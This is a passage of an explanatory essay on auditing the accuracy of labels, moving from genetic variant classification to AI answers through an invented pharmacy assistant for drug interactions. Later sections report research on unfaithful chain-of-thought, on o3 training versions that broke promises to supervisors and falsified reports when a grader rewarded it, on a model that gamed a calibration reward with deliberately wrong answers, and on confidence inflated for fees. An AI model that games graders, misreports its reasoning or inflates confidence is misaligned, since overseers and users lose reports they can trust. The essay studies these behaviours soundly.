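All these figures describe variants whose labels somebody changed. Harrison and Rehm's 796 changed labels could shift the accuracy of all 36,808 by at most about two percentage points. Overall accuracy depends almost entirely on the 36,012 labels that stayed the same, most of them probably because nobody reviewed them. BMJ's *Variant classification changes over time in the clinical molecular diagnostic laboratory setting* (2024) reports that in Ontario's hereditary cancer clinics, laboratories reassessed only 23.7% of variants and reclassified 7.2%. Two of the four American laboratories recorded every review. Among variants evaluated at least twice, 12.3% changed label at one laboratory and 25.2% at the other.

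Laboratories often review a variant because another patient has it, so the reviewed variants aren't a random sample. Suppose 1,000 variants carry the label "likely pathogenic" and only 800 of them are pathogenic. Sick people take more genetic tests, so laboratories might see 10% of the pathogenic variants again but only 2% of the harmless ones. They would then review 80 pathogenic variants and four harmless ones, and the label would appear 95% accurate in the audit when its true accuracy is 80%. An audit can also underestimate accuracy, for instance if a new population database prompts reviews of harmless variants by showing that they are too common to cause the disease.

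Timing can also distort an audit. In the data from Chen and colleagues, upgrades of VUSs came about eight months sooner than downgrades, so a short study would catch a larger share of the upgrades than of the downgrades. Some changes never reach ClinVar. *Improvement of variant reclassification in genetic neurodevelopmental conditions* compared ClinVar with a patient registry for four genes and found significantly more reclassified VUSs in the registry for three of them.

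A classifier's accuracy on settled variants may be a poor guide to its accuracy on uncertain ones. *A machine learning framework for predictive interpretation of variants of uncertain significance* describes a classifier that was right more than 99% of the time when it called a settled variant pathogenic or benign. It called 47.4% of 40,894 VUSs from ClinVar pathogenic and 21.9% benign, whereas laboratories move most of the VUSs they reclassify towards benign. The paper's explanation is that ClinVar's VUSs include many rare, damaging variants. That may be true, but the 99% figure can't confirm it, because it was measured on variants that were easier to settle.

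A later label can also be based on the same evidence as the first. Kobayashi said that the biggest cause of VUS reclassification at Invitae was machine learning applied to existing data. *Ten Years of Experience with an Iterative, Points-based Variant Classification Framework*, which appears to describe the same system, attributes 55% of about 65,000 reclassifications to new machine-learning criteria and 24% to new data under the original criteria. In *Reassessment of variants of uncertain significance in tumor suppressor genes*, new criteria for symptoms and family evidence moved 31 of 101 VUSs to likely pathogenic. These changes may well be improvements, but a laboratory that reaches the same conclusion after rereading its old evidence has confirmed only its reading of that evidence, without learning anything new about the variant.

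A stronger test uses evidence that played no part in the original label. *ClinVar and HGMD genomic variant classification accuracy has improved over time* searched the 1000 Genomes Project, a public collection of volunteers' DNA, for people who should have had an inherited metabolic disease if ClinVar's labels were right. The search turned up eleven variants between 2014 and 2020, and by December 2020 ten of them were no longer classified as pathogenic. Eight of those ten had moved only to "conflicting", which means laboratories still disagreed about them. The method is good at finding variants wrongly labeled pathogenic, but it can't give an error rate for the label as a whole.

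### A random sample of 384

The remedy is to draw variants at random from everything that received the label and have people review them without knowing what the label was. If *p* is the accuracy that the label promises and *E* is the acceptable margin of error, the number of variants needed is

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *E*².

The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. For a 90% label and a margin of 3 percentage points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03², or 384. If the reviewers find that 346 of the 384 variants are pathogenic, the label's accuracy is probably between 87% and 93%. If only 330 are pathogenic, it is probably between 82% and 89%, so the 90% label is too high.

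The laboratory needs 384 reviews whether it has 36,000 labels or a million. A margin of error of 1 point would take nine times as many reviews, or 3,456. Separate estimates for missense variants and heart genes would take another 384 reviews each.

Hiding the first label stops reviewers from simply agreeing with it, but it doesn't give them new evidence. They would label many of the 384 "likely pathogenic" again, which tests only whether laboratories apply the rules consistently. To learn whether the label is true, reviewers would have to commission new evidence for each variant, such as an assay or tests of the patient's relatives. Large-scale assays like those for *BRCA2* help because they also cover variants that nobody has reviewed, but they count as a check only if they weren't used to assign the original label.

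Reviewers make mistakes too. If they are wrong 5% of the time in each direction, a label that is right 90% of the time will appear to be right 86% of the time. An auditor can estimate the reviewers' error rate by including some variants whose status is beyond doubt.

### AI answers that nobody checks

Most answers from a deployed AI system are like the 36,012 unchanged variants in that nobody goes back to them. User complaints are a poor substitute for rechecking, because different error rates can produce the same number of complaints. Suppose a chatbot marks a million answers "90%" and users report 2,000 of them as wrong. If users report one error in 50, there were 100,000 errors and the 90% was accurate. If they report one in 100, there were 200,000 errors and the true figure was 80%.

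A developer could draw 384 of those answers at random and give them to reviewers who can't see the stated confidence. The reviewers won't be able to settle every answer, just as some variants stay uncertain. Suppose they find 300 right and 34 wrong, and can't settle the other 50. The true accuracy could then be anywhere from 78% to 91%, depending on how many of the 50 were right. Dropping the 50 would give 90% and seem to confirm the label, but that figure is probably too high because the hard cases are likely to contain more than their share of errors, so the developer should publish the range.

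Audits are easier when the outcome becomes known without a separate investigation. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) checked a program widely used in American hospitals to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They compared its scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, including stays in which it had given no warning. Its AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.63, while the developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The program missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, and an audit of only the warnings could not have found them.

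Forecasts can also be checked against what happens later, and Glenn Brier devised the Brier score in 1950 to check weather forecasts. In 2024, Ezra Karger and colleagues introduced ForecastBench, a benchmark in which language models give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet and are scored once the outcomes are known. The answers can't be in the training data, and every question with an outcome counts, whether or not anyone doubted the forecast. But the questions are chosen because they will have a clear answer. A model that gives reliable odds on an election may not give reliable odds on whether a user's contract is enforceable, which in most cases no court will ever decide.

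Outcomes can mislead when people act on the prediction. If a system estimates a 90% risk that a machine will fail and the owner repairs it the same day, the machine keeps running and the warning looks like an error. The auditor needs to know what the owner did, but a log of answers and confidence scores won't contain that.

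## Applying the procedure to an AI system, and where it stops working

Suppose a group of hospitals gives its pharmacists an AI assistant for questions about drug interactions. The assistant, the drugs and the numbers here are invented. A pharmacist has a patient who takes drug A, a blood thinner, and is about to start drug B, an antifungal. The assistant searches the literature, grades the evidence and drafts a claim. A program then adds up the points on the genetic scale, starting from a 10% prior. A senior pharmacist reviews the record, and anyone who later asks the same question gets the reviewed claim.

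### The record for one claim

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | "Adults who take drug B for three days or more need half their usual dose of drug A." |
| Tier | Likely (7 points, 95%) |
| Volunteer trial, 2023 | 4 points |
| Enzyme experiment, 2019 | 2 points |
| Two case reports, 2024 | 1 point (the model gave 2, but both reports describe the same patient) |
| Date | 2 February 2026 |
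| Model version | Assistant 3.1, build 412 |
| Reviewer | Senior pharmacist, who opened every source |
| Recipients | 46 pharmacists, 12 of them asking about a current patient |
| Reopen if | A source is retracted, a new trial appears, either drug's official label changes, or the scoring rules change |

The wording includes the conditions (adults, three days or more) because the claim may be false without them. The pharmacy record adds the model version, the recipients and the reopening events to ClinGen's draft format. That draft leaves open whether a record should separate the computed score from one a person has edited. The pharmacy record keeps both, so an auditor can see how often the reviewer corrects the model and in which direction.

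### Withdrawing a source

In June the journal retracts the volunteer trial because someone fabricated the blood measurements. A program searches the records and finds four claims that relied on the trial.

| Claim | Points | Probability | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug B raises the blood level of drug A | 10 → 6 | 99.4% → 90% | Established → likely |
| Halve the dose of drug A with drug B | 7 → 3 | 95% → 50% | Likely → uncertain |
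| Drug C, a related antifungal, needs no change of dose | 6 → 2 | 90% → 32.5% | Likely → uncertain |
| Avoid drug B with drug A in kidney disease | 8 → 4 | 97.5% → 67.5% | Likely → uncertain |

The record for the kidney claim cites a guideline worth 4 points rather than the trial itself, and the guideline relied on that trial alone. The search finds this claim only because the reviewer also recorded where the guideline got its evidence. A program does the recalculation because language models often abandon conclusions that the remaining evidence still supports.

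Three claims have gone from firm to uncertain, and ACMG's order of priority would put them at the top of the list. Among the three, the order depends on the possible harm. Pharmacists who relied on the claim about drug C left the dose of the blood thinner unchanged, so their patients could bleed if the claim is wrong. These pharmacists should be told first, by phone if the patient is still taking both drugs. Those who halved the dose come next, because their patients may be getting too little and could develop a clot. Pharmacists who avoided the combination in kidney disease made the cautious choice and can read about the change in a weekly bulletin. The claim that drug B raises the level of drug A is still likely, so the hospitals only need to amend the record.

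The message about the dose could read: "On 2 February we advised halving drug A for patients who take drug B. A journal has retracted the main study behind that advice, and the right dose is now uncertain. Please check how well the patient's blood is clotting before you change anything."

### Interaction warnings in a real hospital

The example assumes that somebody has measured how much each kind of evidence should count and how often the drug pairs pharmacists ask about really interact. A model's own severity labels would be a poor substitute for those measurements. Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, gave GPT-5 the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients in a Turkish hospital and asked it to report only major or contraindicated interactions.

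GPT-5 produced 726 alerts. UpToDate, a commercial reference that many hospitals use, put 80 of them (11%) in those two categories and listed no interaction for 349. GPT-5 also missed 25 interactions that UpToDate classed as major. UpToDate can be wrong too, so some of the extra alerts may be justified. But a clinician who gets seven alerts per patient, most of them unnecessary, may stop reading them.

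The study's reported sensitivity of 69.8% is the share of GPT-5's "major" classifications that UpToDate also rated "major" (44 of 63), in a comparison of "major" with "contraindicated" in 84 patients. It is easy to misread as the share of dangerous interactions that GPT-5 found.

Models do better on questions with a set answer. In *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025), leading models such as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more accurate than clinical pharmacists on a written test of prescription review. Such a test less often requires deciding when to leave an interaction out, which GPT-5 did badly. Newer models may do this better.

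Ceylan and colleagues could not identify the exact version of GPT-5 that had answered, or confirm that it stayed the same during the two weeks of the study. A hospital in that position could not tell which of its records to recheck after an update. It would need a provider that names each version and announces changes.

### Sharing the cost of review

The same variant can come up again in other patients, and so can the same question about how two drugs interact. If the review of the dosing claim took two hours, that is less than three minutes for each of the 46 pharmacists who used it. Genetics laboratories often don't save time this way, because most variants in ClinVar have a classification from only one laboratory. But a second laboratory that encounters one of these variants can at least find the first one's work.

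Many AI answers have no such second user. Suppose a pharmacist asks for a medication plan for a patient who takes eight drugs, has failing kidneys and is having surgery on Thursday, and the answer contains 30 claims. At ten minutes per claim, a full review would take five hours, and perhaps nobody will ask for the same plan again. Labelling the whole answer "95%" wouldn't help much either. If each claim had a 95% chance of being right and the errors were independent, the chance that all 30 were right would be only 21%.

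However, parts of the plan recur. Eight drugs make 28 pairs, and other pharmacists will have asked about many of those pairs. If a program could split the plan into separate claims, it could match some of them to reviewed records and leave the pharmacist to check the rest.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Researchers usually have a language model split the text into claims, and this works well on encyclopaedic text. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from biographies and from answers about science and geography. Only one claim misstated the original text, and another 13 made no sense without the surrounding sentences.

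Medical advice is harder to split into claims because much of it is conditional. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) ran three splitting methods on 300 answers to patients' questions, then checked the claims from three of those answers by hand.

| Method | Claims per answer | Valid claims in the hand check |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 14 of 75 (19%) |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 28 of 39 (72%) |
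| VeriScore | 3.9 | 9 of 10 (90%) |

VeriScore's claims were nearly all valid, but it found only nine valid claims where MedScore found 28. Three answers are a very small sample, and the team that built MedScore also defined what counted as valid. The difference in the number of claims is more reliable, since it comes from all 300 answers.

Splitting often removed conditions. One sentence was that doctors may recommend a specialist if a patient's tests are uncommon. FActScore split it into several claims, including "The tests are rare", which was not in the answer. The same mistake could reduce the pharmacy claim to "Adults need half their usual dose of drug A", which would be dangerous advice for anyone not taking drug B.

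*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps each condition attached to its claim but checks it separately. If the year is wrong in "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments", that counts as one error, and the rest of the sentence can still be right. On 157 biographies, the resulting accuracy scores correlated with human scores at about 0.9. However, older methods did almost as well, and biographies contain few "only if" conditions. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tests another remedy, checking each fragment again with the full claim in view.

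The number of fragments also affects the score, as *DecMetrics* (2025) points out. If an answer contains one wrong dose, splitting it into four claims gives 75% accuracy and splitting it into 20 gives 95%, although the error is the same. Splitting is useful for finding reviewed records that might apply to a plan, but a pharmacist should compare the conditions before relying on a match. No method can look up the judgement the plan depends on, such as which of two risks matters more for this patient.

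### Reasons that did not produce the answer

An evidence record lists reasons for a claim. If a model wrote the list, those reasons may not be the ones that led to its answer. Researchers call a model's written reasoning its *chain of thought*, and they call it *faithful* if it reflects what determined the answer.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives a harmless example. A model had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. At first it always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and in its reasoning, it attributed the choice to the show's popularity. The model chose the show in 30 of 30 attempts when it was first in the list, but in only four of 30 when it was last. The show's position affected the choice far more than its popularity did, but the model didn't mention position in its reasoning.

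In most tests, researchers plant a hint in the question, such as a note that suggests one of the options. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites an experiment in which reasoning models reported relying on the hint less than 20% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes models that used a hint but reported seeing none.

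Some results are better. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training in one set of tests, and that faithfulness varies with the model and the task. Research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) suggests that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. On easier questions, a model may settle on an answer early and keep writing reasons for it. A planted hint is also easy to omit, so the 20% figure may not apply when models use ordinary evidence.

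For the pharmacy assistant, the damage is limited because a fixed formula calculates the tier. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* distinguishes estimating afterwards which inputs mattered from looking up which records produced a number. The paper was written by employees of a company that sells an alternative to language models, but the distinction is useful. Anyone can look up where the 7 points came from, whatever happened inside the model. A human curator may also start with a hunch and find the evidence later, and the classification is still sound if the evidence is sound.

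The formula doesn't show why the model chose those three sources or gave the trial 4 points. If the model favours whichever article comes first in the search results, as it favoured the first show on the list, the record will look just as convincing. The hospitals could test for this by shuffling the search results and checking whether the grades change. They could also reverse a source's finding in a test copy and see whether its grade changes. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) proposes a similar check for reasoning steps, in which a statement counts as irrelevant if its opposite leads to the same answer.

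### Models that learn what the grader wants

Unlike a DNA variant, a language model can change when developers change how they score it, because they train it on scores from an automated grader (*reinforcement learning*). The model may learn to do what its developers intended or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

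Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty, and the other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by using a certain editing tool, which it had to promise a supervisor not to use.

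| Broke the promise | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. The team also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Later versions increasingly sided with the grader over users and company leaders, but their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The later versions therefore probably hadn't just absorbed the documents better.

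The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks. The versions had no safety training, so the o3 that OpenAI released may behave differently. Reading the model's reasoning would not reliably reveal the problem, because in a separate set of tests, two of the versions discussed the grader in about 31% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in about 40%.

Højmark and colleagues did not test whether this tendency extends to stated confidence. If it does, a model that reports "90%" would be reporting the number it predicts will score well. Under a proper scoring rule with an accurate grader, that number is also the model's actual estimate of its chance of being correct. The two differ when the grader makes predictable mistakes or rewards something else. If the pharmacy assistant's developer trained it on users' ratings, and pharmacists rated firm answers more highly,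 its stated confidence could rise without any gain in accuracy.

A model can also learn during training to exploit a flaw in the scoring rule. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) doubles the Brier penalty in the reward that Damani and colleagues used. The best expected reward for an honest attempt is then *p* × (2*p* − 1), where *p* is the chance of being right. This is negative when *p* is below 50%, so a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores higher, at zero. The logarithmic score has the same problem.

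A small model trained this way got 9.6% of the hardest questions in one set right, compared with 21.0% for a model rewarded only for right answers. On a set of maths problems, its accuracy fell from about 53% to almost zero, even on the easiest ones. Some of its answers were just "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. With the original penalty, accuracy stayed close to that of the model rewarded only for right answers.

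### Confidence reports when trust pays

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) tested a language model's confidence reports by having it play an agent that earned a fee whenever a simulated user gave it a task, whether or not it succeeded. Before each task, the researchers told the model its true chance of success, so it did not have to estimate it. The model still reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail, and on 98% of those it would probably complete.

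If the two kinds of task were equally common, about 36% of the high-confidence reports would concern tasks the model predicted it would fail. A sceptical user could discount all the high-confidence reports but couldn't tell which ones needed it, and recalibration has the same limit.

The researchers then used real maths questions and let the model estimate its own chances of being right. When they asked it directly, its average confidence was about 10 percentage points above its accuracy. In the game the gap was 19 points, and the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers was half as large. Answers with at least 90% confidence were right 87% of the time under direct questioning and 74% in the game.

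They also prove that honest reporting can't last in their simplified, two-round version of the game. If the user believes every report is honest, they attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck and trust the agent no less. An agent that earns a fee for each task then gains by always reporting high confidence.

The model was playing a role with a stated payment, so the experiment doesn't show that assistants in ordinary use inflate their confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that average stated confidence hardly changed when researchers varied the penalty for a wrong answer. Perhaps a penalty for errors has less effect than a reward for being chosen. Stated confidence can also shift for no strategic reason. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the tone of the prompt alone raised it in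 three small models, and that telling the models to match their internal probabilities made no significant difference.

In the pharmacy example, the model's stated confidence doesn't affect the tier, but the model still grades the evidence and could inflate those grades. A reviewer should therefore regrade a random sample of sources without seeing the model's points. The sample should come from ordinary use, because a model may grade more carefully when it recognises a test.

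### Which uses suit the procedure

The full procedure works best for factual claims that recur in a regulated field, such as drug interactions, maximum doses, tax thresholds or fire-safety requirements. These claims can have fixed wording, so one review can serve many users. The sources are usually public and dated, and official bodies announce changes to them. The users are often professionals with accounts, so the provider can reach them, and they know how to act on a correction. Even for these claims, somebody first has to calibrate the points for the subject.

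Only parts of the procedure suit one-off advice, such as the medication plan for the patient taking eight drugs, a reply to a landlord or a decision about a job offer. The system can link the recurring facts to reviewed records, mark the doubtful ones and keep a dated copy of the answer. It shouldn't attach a tier to the recommendation as a whole, because there is no set of similar cases to check it against and much of it depends on what the person wants. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026) describes a psychiatric assistant that generally could not answer questions about drug interactions, and argues that it was right to pass them to a clinician, since most depend on the patient's circumstances. The judgement in the medication plan should go to a clinician for the same reason, even if the system has reviewed every pair of drugs in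 the plan.

Revision comes too late when an action can't be undone. For example, an AI agent may delete the only copy of a file, transfer money to a fraudster or publish a private document. A perfect record would help investigators and might prevent another mistake, but it wouldn't reverse the action. Genetics has the same problem when a patient has an organ removed because of a variant that a laboratory later downgrades.

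The safeguards then have to come before the action. The agent can choose a reversible version, such as moving a file to an archive for 30 days instead of deleting it. If none exists, a person should approve the action, and the required confidence should rise with the possible harm. If a wrong action does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the agent should need more than 99% confidence. Confirming a 99% success rate to within half a percentage point would take about 1,500 randomly chosen cases with known outcomes, which few developers will have for a rare and irreversible action.

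The pharmacy assistant would fall into this last category if the hospitals let it change prescriptions by itself. A pharmacist who reads "halve the dose" can still notice that the patient stopped taking drug B yesterday. If the assistant changes the dose automatically, a nurse may give the new dose before anyone looks at the record.
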